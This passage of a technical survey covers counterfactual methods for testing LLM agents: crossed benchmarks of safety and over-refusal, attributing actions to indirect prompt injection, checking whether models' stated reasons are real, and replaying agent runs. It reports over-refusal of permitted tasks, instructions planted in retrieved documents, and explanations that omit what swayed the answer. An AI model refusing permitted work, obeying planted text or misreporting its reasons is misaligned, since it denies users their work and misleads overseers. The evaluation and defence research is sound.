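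Yang and colleagues tested 14 models, and three setups that ran a model inside an existing agent program, on 1,000 sets of tasks (4,000 tasks in total). GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that sounded risky. Kimi K3 was equally safe and completed 58.7%, so that level of safety doesn't require so much refusal. By contrast, an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the risky-sounding permitted tasks but was safe on only 66.4% of the routine-looking forbidden ones.

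The published table has no separate score for the routine permitted tasks, which test competence, so the 28.7% does not show that GPT-5.5 was too cautious on all the other tasks. The table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 65.9% for handling all four versions correctly. If each version had the same number of scored runs, GPT-5.5's success rate on the routine permitted tasks could be anywhere from 35% to 100%.

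A second experiment is better evidence of overcaution. Yang and colleagues trained another model to rewrite the agent's reasoning just before each action, and left the agent and its tools unchanged. GPT-5.5 then completed 57.8% of the risky-sounding permitted tasks and was still safe on 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden ones, so it was probably already able to do many of the tasks it had failed. However, safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5% with the rewritten reasoning.

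The small model SmolLM3-3B is more like the incompetent agent. It was safe on 78.7% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks, but it handled only 2.6% of all tasks correctly. By the same arithmetic, it completed at most about 6% of the routine permitted tasks.

Language models read each run and score it from 0 to 3. Human graders' helpfulness scores were within one point of the models' in 91% of comparisons. But a one-point difference can change whether a run passes, because 2 is a pass and 1 is a fail.

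### The user's request or the retrieved text

Editing two features at once can also show where an action came from. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. Suppose an agent reads a shared document and then proposes to email a file to an outside address. The instruction may have come from the user or from the document.

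Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, restore the moment just before the action and replay it under four conditions. The user's request is either kept or replaced, and the retrieved text is either kept or cleaned of instructions. In the simplest cases, the agent would respond like this:

| User's request | Retrieved text | If the user asked for the email | If the document asked for it |
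|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Proposes it | Proposes it |
| Kept | Cleaned | Proposes it | Doesn't |
| Replaced | Kept | Doesn't | Proposes it |
| Replaced | Cleaned | Doesn't | Doesn't |

*AgentSentry* is a defence that runs while the agent works, not a benchmark. Its main alarm goes off if cleaning the text makes the proposed action disappear even though the user's request is kept, and if the original text also prompts an action without the request but the cleaned text does not. Other rules check for influence that builds up over several steps or takes effect later. The replays compare proposed actions without carrying them out, so the test works even though nothing in the world can depend on the choices it compares.

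The comparison that keeps the user's request is more convincing. The other replaces the request with a question about whether the retrieved text is meant to direct the agent, which gives the model a different task. Cleaning the text also depends on the model's answer to that question, because it removes the passages identified there. If the model misses a planted instruction, the instruction stays in the text and the comparison shows no difference.

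Zhang and colleagues tested the defence with three models on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as banking and travel booking that includes planted instructions. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed an average of 76.1% of the users' tasks while under attack. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 26.2% of the time on average. The defence intervened wrongly in 2.1% to 5.2% of harmless tasks. The whole system also blocks actions that neither the user's request nor other trusted evidence supports, so these results don't measure the accuracy of the four-way comparison alone.

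### Checking the reason a model gives

Testers can use the same method to check a model's explanations. If X is the stated reason for a choice, they can change X and see whether the choice changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate a search for the features of a prompt that cause odd behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They sample 30 responses to each prompt, and a second model looks for anything unexpected. The second model then suggests causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and collects 30 new responses after each edit.

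Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference, which ruled out that code as the cause.

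In a second case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses, about as often as if it had picked two shows at random.

The show was just as famous at the end of the list, so fame alone can't explain the original result. Fame might still have some influence, perhaps by making up for a bad position. To test that directly, the investigator would have to put an obscure show first.

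Models can also leave out a reason that affected their answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, and added the user's opinion. They selected 150 cases in which adding the opinion made the model at least 50 percentage points more likely to agree with it. When they asked the model to explain its answers, it mentioned the opinion in about 1% of these cases.

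Reading Gemma's internal activity did not replace making the edits, because it did not improve predictions of which edits would change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 made these predictions after reading transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen edit that changed behaviour above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.814 from the transcripts alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three tools for interpreting Gemma's internal activity.

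### Which part of a stored record matters

Agents that keep a log of earlier attempts raise a similar problem. If an agent picks the option with the best score in its log, it may be responding to the score, the option's name or its position in the list. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes one of these at a time and asks the agent the same question again.

Experimenters gave GPT-6 Astra a log of 24 trials and asked it to choose among four ways of selecting training data for a classifier. Reassigning the scores to different options changed about 81% of its choices, after a correction for random variation. Moving each option and its score together to another place in the log changed none of its choices, and neither did renaming the options in both the log and the menu. The agent was therefore following the scores. But when the experimenters hid the scores, renaming options that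 had meaningful names changed about 12% of choices, so the features that drive a decision can depend on what other information is available.

A standard accuracy test can miss such differences. Xu and colleagues trained five pairs of small networks to make identical choices, both with the original log and with no log. When they moved each option together with its score, one network in each pair never changed its choices, while the other changed between 54% and 80% of them.

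Xu and colleagues measure outcomes separately from choices, since a different choice may be just as good. In a planning task, GPT-6 Astra began with eight recorded trials, ran three experiments of its own and then submitted a design. Reassigning the recorded scores cut the quality of its final designs from 0.618 to 0.359, even though its own experiments gave it correct measurements. A random search that started from the same altered log reached 0.443. In a debugging task, reassigned scores changed 60% of first choices but only 17% of final submissions, because the agent often recovered.

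### How the edits go wrong

An edit may change more than the tester intended. When Karvonen and colleagues checked their edits, they discarded about 10% for changing several things at once. They discarded about another 10% because the result did not recur when an agent made the edit again from a description. Comparing the risky-sounding permitted invoice with the routine-looking forbidden one has the same problem as the first group, because both wording and permission change. To isolate permission, a tester has to compare two versions in the same column of the invoice table.

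An edit can also change too little. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a web agent that chose from a list of page elements. Corrupting the list didn't change the agent's choice if the chosen element also appeared in its history. A tester might conclude that the agent ignored the list, when it had the same information in its history. The paper describes clean counterfactuals as "rarely possible" in realistic agent tasks, because every run has its own sequence of events.

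Some edits produce situations that would rarely occur. One permitted task in *AgentBoundary* begins "Penetrate the senior class bulletin system and zero in on Maya Chen", though its aim is to publish praise of a student. Human reviewers found the wording natural and fluent in 99.7% of the sets, but fluent wording can still be something no teacher would write. Alarming words are ordinarily evidence that a request is improper, and the crossed design deliberately removes that connection. The design can therefore show that an agent relies on wording, but a 28.7% completion rate on such tasks doesn't predict how often the agent would refuse ordinary work.

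An odd scene may also make the agent suspect a test. If it suspects one in both versions, it may behave well in both, which would hide a real difference. If only one version looks artificial, the tester may mistake the effect of suspicion for the effect of permission. Karvonen and colleagues cite unspoken awareness of being tested as an example of a cause with no clean counterfactual. A tester can at least make both versions equally realistic and repeat the comparison in several settings.

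A single run of each version is weak evidence of an edit's effect when the agent's policy is random. Suppose an agent makes a payment in half its runs, whatever the request says. One run of each version will give different results half the time, although the edit has no effect. Even with 30 runs of each, the two payment rates will differ by more than 25 percentage points about one time in twenty. Karvonen and colleagues allow for this by counting an edit as effective only if it changes the rate by at least 50 points and as ineffective only if it changes the rate by 15 points or less, and they exclude edits that fall in between.

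Yang and colleagues ran each task once per configuration. That is enough to estimate an average over 1,000 tasks to within about 3 points, but not to show that an agent reliably fails a particular task. Xu and colleagues ask the agent twice under each condition. They take the rate at which answers differ between conditions and subtract the rate at which they differ within a condition. For the agent that pays half the time, both rates are 50%, so the corrected effect is zero.

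## Changing one step of a recorded run

When an agent fails a long task, its developers usually want to know which step to fix. They can look for it by going back to one step of the recorded run, making the agent do something else there and letting it continue. The procedure is:

1. Restore the agent's conversation and its environment to their state just before step t.
2. Carry out a replacement action instead of the recorded one, and show the agent the result.
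3. Let the same agent continue on its own until it finishes, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Repeat this k times, because the agent's policy is random.
5. Run k placebo continuations from the same point, keeping the recorded action at step t.
6. Subtract the placebo success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the difference "causal repair". Subtracting the placebo result removes the successes that the agent would have had after any restart, so a replacement that makes no difference scores about zero. The subtraction assumes that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found no reported measurement of this match for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed.

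### A repair worth 60 points

In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, an agent in a simulated online shop had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It took 44 steps and failed the final check because its email to the customer, at step 43, was incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro read the whole run and proposed a replacement email. The agent then succeeded in 4 of 5 continuations, compared with 1 of 5 placebos, an effect of 60 percentage points.

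Five runs of each kind leave a lot of uncertainty. Using Wilson's method, which suits small samples, the 95% interval for the success rate is 38% to 96% with the new email and 4% to 62% with the old one. The corresponding interval for the difference is about 0 to 83 percentage points. With twenty runs of each kind and the same success rates, it would narrow to 29 to 77 points.

The same run shows why the placebo has to start at the same step as the replacement. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five continuations. With the placebo at step 42, the agent succeeded 3 times out of 5, probably because it got to write the email again. The new refund therefore scored −60 points, but it would have scored only −20 compared with the placebo from step 43, which had kept the bad email.

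Placebos matter even when the chosen failures look stable. Canale and Soulis kept only failures in which the agent rarely recovered (3.5% of the time on average) when restarted at its first irreversible action, such as a refund. When they restarted the same runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a model that proposed useless changes at random steps would get credit for those successes.

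### Why early steps look guilty

The procedure above needs someone to propose a better action. Causal Agent Replay, Shah's tool, can also search for the responsible step without a proposal, by letting the agent decide again. Its five interventions are to resample the action at a step from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, and switch to another model from that step onwards.

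When an action is redrawn, the agent also makes every later decision again. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides to pay a refund that it should refuse, and then issues the payment. Each time the agent makes the refund decision again, it has a 50% chance of getting it wrong. The look-up and the payment never change the outcome by themselves.

| Restart at | What the agent does again | Chance of a wrong refund |
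|---|---|---|
| Step 1, the look-up | Look-up, decision and payment | 50% |
| Step 2, the decision | Decision and payment | 50% |
| Step 3, the payment | Payment | 100% |

The recorded run ended in a wrong refund, so restarting at the look-up seems to help as much as restarting at the decision. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which here is step 2. He calls this step the "point of commitment" because deciding again after it no longer corrects the outcome.

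A placebo would lead to the same conclusion. Keeping the recorded look-up and redrawing everything after it is the same as restarting at step 2. This gives 50%, as does restarting at step 1, so the look-up itself contributes nothing. Keeping the recorded decision is the same as restarting at step 3, which gives 100%, so the decision contributes 50 percentage points.

A weakness of the rule is that the step it selects can depend on how many continuations the tester runs. Suppose the agent notices its mistake at step 3 and withholds the payment in 5% of continuations. Twenty continuations probably won't distinguish that rate from zero, so the rule selects step 2. A thousand continuations would reveal the difference, and the rule would then select step 3, even though the agent made the wrong decision at step 2. A tester should report the effect at every step as well as the step that the rule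 selects.

### Failures that need two wrong steps

Changing one step at a time also gives misleading totals when a failure needs two mistakes. Shah tests this with an invented model of three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if the first two both go wrong. The total effect he reports, 0.91, implies that each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of a bad outcome is then:

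- 9% if the agent redraws both steps (0.3 × 0.3)
- 30% if the tester keeps one recorded mistake and the agent redraws the other step
- 100% if the tester keeps both mistakes.

If the tester redraws only the first step, the chance of a bad outcome falls by 70 percentage points, and it falls by the same amount if the tester redraws only the second. The two reductions add up to 140 points, although the two mistakes together raise the risk by only 91 points, from 9% to 100%.

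The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids this double-counting. It adds the recorded mistakes one at a time and averages each one's effect over every possible order. The first mistake adds 21 percentage points if it is added before the second (9% to 30%) and 70 if it is added after (30% to 100%), an average of 45.5. The second mistake's share is the same, so the two add up to 91. Shah's estimates from random samples were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes, and about 0 for the irrelevant third step.

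Real runs are harder. The number of combinations of steps doubles with each extra step. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps, so a tester can only sample some of the orderings of the steps. Many combinations are also artificial. If the agent redraws step 5 while the tester keeps the recorded action at step 10, that action may refer to an order the agent never looked up this time.

Shah validated both methods only on invented models in which he had set the answer in advance. Every attribution tool should have such tests because they can expose errors in the arithmetic, but they don't show how well the methods find the responsible step in a real agent's run.

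### Scoring models by the repairs they propose

Canale and Soulis use step replacement to test how well language models diagnose other agents' failures. They gave four small models back-office tasks in a simulated online shop, such as finding the current refund policy among outdated ones. They kept a failure only if the agent had also failed at least two of three attempts at the same task and rarely recovered after a restart, which left 62 failures.

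Each of 13 models then read every failed run and named one step to change and one replacement action. Canale and Soulis deleted free-text explanations from the replacement and shortened other text, so that a model couldn't pass the agent a plan. They ran five continuations with each replacement and five placebo continuations.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, with an average repair of +51.3 points and a 95% interval of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. No difference between any two of the 13 models was statistically significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for making 78 pairwise comparisons, about four of which would differ at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4.

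More continuations per repair wouldn't improve the ranking much. Using one instead of five would shift a model's score by only about 3 points on average, because errors on individual runs largely cancel out over 62 failures. A larger set of failures would help more. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two models would take about 84 failures, and a 5-point difference about 337.

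The results may not apply to other agents, since one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis looked for failures by a stronger agent, they found three repeated failures in 210 attempts, and the agent recovered from each at least 60% of the time after a restart. This kind of test is therefore less informative about occasional mistakes, where the placebo often succeeds anyway.

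Proposing a repair afterwards is also easier in one way than stepping in while the agent works, because the model has the information that the run failed. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged +45.2 points on the failed runs when it was given the complete runs. It averaged +30.6 when it was shown them as they unfolded, without the outcome, and could replace one irreversible action. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

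### Scoring models by human labels

Most benchmarks of failure diagnosis instead check whether a model names the same step as a human reader. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the best known, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by teams of agents (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. This is a counterfactual definition, but the three annotators applied it by reading the logs.

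The definition also assumes that every step after the correction goes right. In a replay, however, the same agent carries on and may make another mistake. A label can therefore be correct by its own definition even if correcting that step wouldn't have led the agent to succeed.

People find these judgements difficult. The Who&When annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. For a similar benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports agreement of 0.64 on the failing step before discussion and 0.72 on the responsible agent, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best method that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested in 2025 matched the labelled step in Who&When 14.2% of the time. Published methods have since reached 28% on one part of that benchmark and 52% on the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection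 and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

A method may get a high match rate without reading the run at all. On three sets of customer-service failures, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, because of how they had assigned the labels. They replayed each run to find the first database change that made success impossible. If there wasn't one, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 had a step that made success impossible, and on those, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

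The 67% to 96% range comes from this labelling rule, though Canale and Soulis cite it as a weakness of existing benchmarks in general. On the human-labelled Who&When runs, the best fixed guess is right only 12% to 16% of the time. On the Who&When runs by a hand-built team of agents, the best method in the original 2025 results found 8.8% of the labelled steps, fewer than the 12% found by always naming the last step.

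The last-step shortcut works badly when the score depends on repairing the run. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged +45.2 points when it could choose any step, but only +28.1 when it had to replace the last one. But when models freely chose the last step, the agent succeeded 90% of the time, often because a single action was missing at the end.

Canale and Soulis also measured how often each model chose the step that most other models chose, as a stand-in for agreement with labels. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on this measure and eighth on repair, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. Canale and Soulis conclude that agreement and repair are different abilities. This is plausible, but the 0.43 correlation is weak evidence for it, because the repair ranking was itself unstable. When they split the 62 failures randomly in half and ranked the models by repair on each half, the rankings from the two halves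 had an average correlation of only 0.47.

### How far step-level credit can be trusted

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested whether replay gives consistent results when repeated. He took 172 steps from an agent's recorded runs in a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step he tried the recorded action and four alternatives, with 16 continuations of each, then repeated the whole experiment with new random draws, for 27,520 continuations in total. A step's credit was the success rate after the recorded action minus the average rate after the four alternatives.

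The two sets of credits had a correlation of 0.736, so they broadly agreed on the size of the effects. When Zhang compared only the order of the steps, the correlation fell to 0.330, probably because many steps have little effect and chance decides their order. Within individual runs, the sets agreed on which of two steps mattered more in 103 of the 150 pairs where neither set had a tie. Only 3 of the 172 steps had an effect that Zhang could distinguish from zero. With 16 continuations per action, a claim that one step mattered more than another will usually be unreliable.

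Zhang then tried to rescue 30 failed runs. Zhang used a score to choose which of four steps to change, a first set of continuations to choose the best alternative action at that step, and a second set to measure how well that action worked. Using the same set for both choosing and measuring would tend to overstate the action's success rate. If four alternatives each succeed 20% of the time and a tester tries each one five times, the one with the best results will have succeeded in about 39% of its trials, on average.

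With two of the scores, one of them based on the agent's confidence at each step, the new action raised the success rate by 8.5 points over repeating the recorded action at the same step. The interval was 0.6 to 20.6 points, so the new actions probably helped. But when Zhang chose the step at random and picked the action in the same way, the result was only 3.3 points worse, with an interval from 2.1 points better to 13.3 points worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the scores found a better place to intervene than random choice did. A tester needs this comparison with random steps before crediting a method with finding the right one.

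### The repair and the cause

An action that repairs a run needn't correct the mistake that caused the failure. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either reading the policy or paying the right amount would repair the run. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces steps and reruns the later ones to find small changes that turn a failure into a success. Such a change shows what would have worked, but the recorded action at that step may have been harmless.

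Errors often originate before the step that people label. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 88 failed Who&When runs and mark the earliest fault that led to each failure. It marked an earlier step than the human label in 37 runs, the same step in 40 and a later one in 11. When it marked an earlier step, that step had usually put a false assumption into a plan, and the labelled step acted on it. Nobody has checked these annotations by replaying the runs, and the paper reports no comparison with human annotators using the same instructions.

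For the agent that skipped the policy, the various definitions give different answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where did the error enter? (Wang and colleagues) | Step 5 |
| Where could one replacement action lead to success? (Canale and Soulis) | Step 5 or step 40 |
| What is the last step at which deciding again helps? (Shah) | Step 40 if the agent sometimes checks the policy on a second try, otherwise an earlier step |
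| When did success become impossible? (Naagarajan and Streif) | Step 40, if nobody can reverse the payment |

Some causes also can't be repaired with one action. In *ReplayRCA*, 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, and runs with three or more kinds of error gained only 13 points on average. As with the two simultaneous approvals, a step can contribute to a failure even if changing that step alone would not change the outcome.

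Sometimes no agent's step explains the final answer. Wang and colleagues found that 25 of the 58 Who&When runs by the hand-built team ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then submitted an answer that none of the agents had written. Human annotators blamed the coordinating agent in 4 of these runs and another agent in 21. Those agents may have made mistakes earlier, but correcting the mistakes would not necessarily have prevented the filter from stopping the coordinating agent.

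To test whether skipping the policy caused the wrong refund, a tester should also compare continuations in which the agent reads the policy at step 5 with continuations in which it reads an irrelevant document of similar length. If only the policy leads to the right refund, the missing information is a good explanation of the failure. If both documents help equally, the agent may have just needed another chance to think.

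## Checking that a replay restores the original state

A test that changes one step of a recorded run assumes that everything else matches the original. In Pearl's terms, the tester holds the background factors fixed by copying them instead of inferring them from the evidence.

A placebo continuation is not enough to check that a replay restores the original state. Suppose the refund agent's login has expired by the time the tester restores the run. Both the placebo and the replacement then start with an agent that can't issue refunds. The comparison between them is fair, but it applies to an agent without a valid login, not to the run that failed.

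### What a tester has to restore

| Part of the state | What can happen if the replay gets it wrong |
|---|---|
| Files and databases | The agent looks up an order and finds it already refunded |
| The memory of running programs | A program relies on a file that no longer exists |
| The history that the agent sees | The agent repeats a step or forgets a promise to the customer |
| Credentials | The system refuses a request that it originally accepted |
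| The clock | The deadline for a refund has passed |
| The position of random-number streams | A tool fails at a different point in the run |

A replay has to restore files and memory from the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that restoring only the files leaves a running program holding data in memory that is no longer on disk, while restoring only the program's memory leaves it working with files that have since changed. *DeltaBox* therefore saves both together, between two of the agent's actions. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for coding agents, avoids the problem by forbidding background processes, so nothing is still running when it copies the files.

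Neither method can restore services outside the machine. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), on agents that use graphical interfaces, restores even a browser's memory but closes its network connections. It warns that when outside services are involved, its consistency tests don't prove that the restored state is equivalent to the original. Some systems also change the state on purpose. When *Agent libOS* (2026) forks a run, it removes permissions that have expired or that allow only a limited number of uses. This is sensible for security, but the fork may be unable to do something the original agent could.

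A tester can rebuild a state, rather than copy it, by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning. Canale and Soulis do this in their simulated shop and check that every tool result matches the recording byte for byte before they change anything. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) rebuilt the states of coding agents and compared return codes, which show whether a command succeeded. All but one of the 11,702 codes matched. This check is weaker because a command can succeed both times but print something different. *SWE-Residual* (2026) checks only that an agent can work in the rebuilt state and that the task's tests still fail there. That may be enough to compare agents that start from the same rebuilt state, but not to explain the original run.

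### Five matching copies, all different from the original

A common way to check a copy is to compare its hash with the original's. A hash is a short code computed from the saved data, and different data will almost certainly have different hashes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether states with identical hashes also continue in the same way.

The test used 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. A fixed script chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Each state was restored as five copies with identical hashes. The five copies matched one another as they continued in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

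The cause was the random-number generator that decided which tool calls failed. It produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the snapshot didn't record the original run's position in that sequence. If the original run had used 12 numbers when the tester saved the state, it would use the 13th next, but every copy would start again from the first. All five copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, but not the same ones as the original.

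The copies diverged from the original in 38% and 83% of states, hardly better than the 45% and 84% that Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated for runs with unrelated random numbers. The original run was reproducible, since two fresh runs with the same seed agreed in all 24 states. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position of the random stream and restored it with the rest of the state, every difference disappeared.

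A tester should therefore compare restored copies with the original run, or with a second run that carries out the recorded actions from the start. Comparing the copies only with one another would have given a perfect score here. The hash check detected all 45 changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp made to single fields in the data it covered, but no hash can show that the snapshot left something out.

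Comparing final results would also have missed the problem, because the script retried failed calls up to ten times and the final grade was the same in every comparison. A language model might instead change its plan after a failed call. The experiment didn't include a model, so it doesn't show how often the missing position would change an agent's behaviour.

Restoration can also fail without an error message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found this in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. They replaced the database files with saved copies, but the program kept using the databases already in memory.

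### 42 or 68 faithful replays out of 71

The number of replays that count as faithful depends on what the tester compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of AppWorld runs by GPT-4o, without calling a model. One method used the settings declared in the archive, including the seed. The other also reset the random-number generator to that seed before every step. They accepted a replay only if it passed in two separate attempts.

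| What had to match the archive | Accepted with the declared settings | Accepted with reseeding at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and the grader's verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and the verdict | 66 | 70 |
| The verdict only | 70 | 70 |

With reseeding, 26 runs that had failed the strictest check passed it. Most of these failures came from differences in the text of login tokens, the codes an app issues when someone logs in. AppWorld draws a token's expiry time at random, so the printed text can vary from one attempt to the next. Of the 29 runs that failed the strictest check under the declared settings, 25 first differed from the archive in this text. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code, 24 of the 25 ended with the right database changes and verdict, and the other timed out.

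The remaining gap of four runs was real. Their databases contained different text messages and password-reset codes, although the printed output and verdict matched.

The looser check may not be better for a live agent, which reads the printed text and might act differently if a token changes. Liu and Lu executed fixed code, which can't react to a different token. Even the strictest check can miss a difference that matters later. In one run that logged in 20 times, the original log contained a single repeated token. The reseeded replay also produced one token, while the replay with the declared settings produced 20 different ones. Both replays passed because only the first token appeared in the printed output.

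Liu and Lu then added a short program to the end of both replays. It logged out with the latest token, then tried to add an item to a playlist with the first token. In the reseeded replay the two tokens were the same, so logging out had cancelled the first one and the app refused the request. In the other replay the request succeeded. A replay that had passed every check could therefore have misled a tester about what would have happened if the agent had logged out.

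The audit covers only one old version of AppWorld and one model's runs. It shows that reseeding at every step reproduces more of the archive, but not that the original software reseeded this way. It didn't measure whether poor replays lead to wrong conclusions about which step caused a failure.

### The same continuation or the same odds

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two standards for a replay. In an exact replay, the restored run continues identically to the original if the agent follows a fixed script and the random draws are the same. Under the distributional standard, individual continuations may differ, but each outcome must be as likely from the restored state as from the original one.

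A tester needs exact replay to find out what would have happened in a particular run with the same random outcomes. The distributional standard is enough for estimating an average, such as how often an agent succeeds after a replacement email. A snapshot that omits the position of the random stream doesn't allow exact replay, but it can meet the distributional standard because tools still fail 5% of the time. A snapshot with an expired login will usually fail both standards.

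To average results across copies, each copy also needs different random draws. If all five copies start from the same point in the random number stream, they get the same random tool results until their actions diverge, so five successes might reflect one lucky sequence of draws.

A single mismatch refutes a claim of exact replay. To support the distributional standard, the tester must choose a measure and the largest difference they will tolerate, then collect enough runs to rule out a larger one. If the agent succeeds in 10 of 20 restored continuations and 10 of 20 reference continuations, the true success rates could still differ by about 30 percentage points in either direction. Ruling out a difference of more than 5 points would require about 770 runs of each kind.

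Exact replay may be impossible when another company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and it didn't reproduce its earlier response in any of four comparisons. A model on a system they controlled did so in all 34 comparisons. Four comparisons are very few and don't show what caused the variation, but testers can run the same check on their own provider before relying on exact replay.

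### Editing the history but not the world

Sometimes the tester wants to know how an earlier mistake affected the rest of a run. Suppose the refund agent paid the wrong customer at step 10 and later failed the task. The simplest test is to delete the payment from the conversation and let the agent continue, but this doesn't reverse the payment in the database.

| Payment in the conversation? | Payment in the database? | The situation |
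|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The original run |
| No | Yes | The money is gone, but the agent doesn't know |
| Yes | No | The money is still there, but the agent thinks it has paid |
| No | No | The agent never made the payment |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of reading about the mistake in a world where it has already happened, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. This excludes the effects of the missing money itself, such as blocking the correct refund. The second row is also unusual because the agent may find a payment with no explanation in its history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the mistake's total effect requires either forking the run before the mistake or repairing both the history and the world.

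The starting state can greatly affect how well an agent performs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correctly repaired code, but 36.5% when they started from the code their own earlier work had produced.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restored agents to a point just after an error, carried out a known fix in the world and added it to the agent's history. Across 18 situations and ten models, this raised task success by 44 percentage points compared with leaving the error in place (95% interval 30 to 60). It doesn't recreate a run without the error, because the agent still sees the error followed by its correction. In 20 of the 180 runs, the agent undid the fix at some point.

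### What to report about a replay test

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who uses replay to explain a failure should publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. Liu and Lu add that testers should state what the reference is and when the comparison is made. In their audit, exporting the databases after the grader had run would have cut the number of accepted replays from 68 to 58, because the grader had redirected the export to a different copy of the data.

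Testers should also report the runs they couldn't restore, because these may not be typical. Under the declared settings, Liu and Lu accepted all 41 runs with at most one login but only 1 of the 30 with more. Keeping only the faithful replays would therefore have excluded nearly every run with repeated logins. Dokme and colleagues keep such cases in their totals and count them as not recovered, but this can make a model look worse because of a fault in the test software.

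For the refund agent, a complete statement might contain the following, with invented numbers:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The change | The agent reads the refund policy at step 5 instead of skipping it |
| What the replay restores | Files, databases, program memory, conversation, logins and clock, from a snapshot taken before step 5 |
| What it doesn't restore | The courier's live website |
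| The standard | Distributional, with success rates no more than 10 points apart, a limit chosen before the test |
| The reference | Continuations with nothing changed, after carrying out steps 1 to 4 again from the start |
| The comparison | The grader's verdict, plus the databases at step 5, before the grader runs |
| The agreement | 198 successes in 400 restored continuations and 202 in 400 reference ones, a difference of −1 point (95% interval −8 to 6) |
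| A test of the check itself | It detected all 20 copies in which the tester had deliberately altered a record |
| Failed restorations | 3 of the 403 attempts, all in runs with an expired login |

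## What this particular run would have done

Suppose the refund agent receives a claim with no delivery record. It can refuse the claim, ask the customer for evidence, or pay. With its current prompt, it refuses 50% of such claims, asks for evidence on 30% and pays 20%. A developer then adds a line to the prompt about settling claims quickly, and the agent now refuses 30%, asks on 30% and pays 40%. Before the edit, the agent asked for evidence on one particular claim. What would it have done on that claim with the new prompt?

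To find out what this particular run would have done with the new prompt, the tester has to keep the chance factors that led the agent to ask, and change only the prompt. If the tester simply runs the agent again with the new prompt, it will refuse in 30% of reruns, ask in 30% and act in 40%. Those figures would be the same if the agent had originally refused or acted. A rerun skips Pearl's abduction step, which uses the fact that the agent asked to infer the chance factors, so it answers the interventional question instead of the counterfactual one.

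The two questions have the same answer if nothing is random, for example when the agent always takes its most probable option and its tools are deterministic. Otherwise, the tester needs a model of how chance affects the choice.

### Reusing the noise

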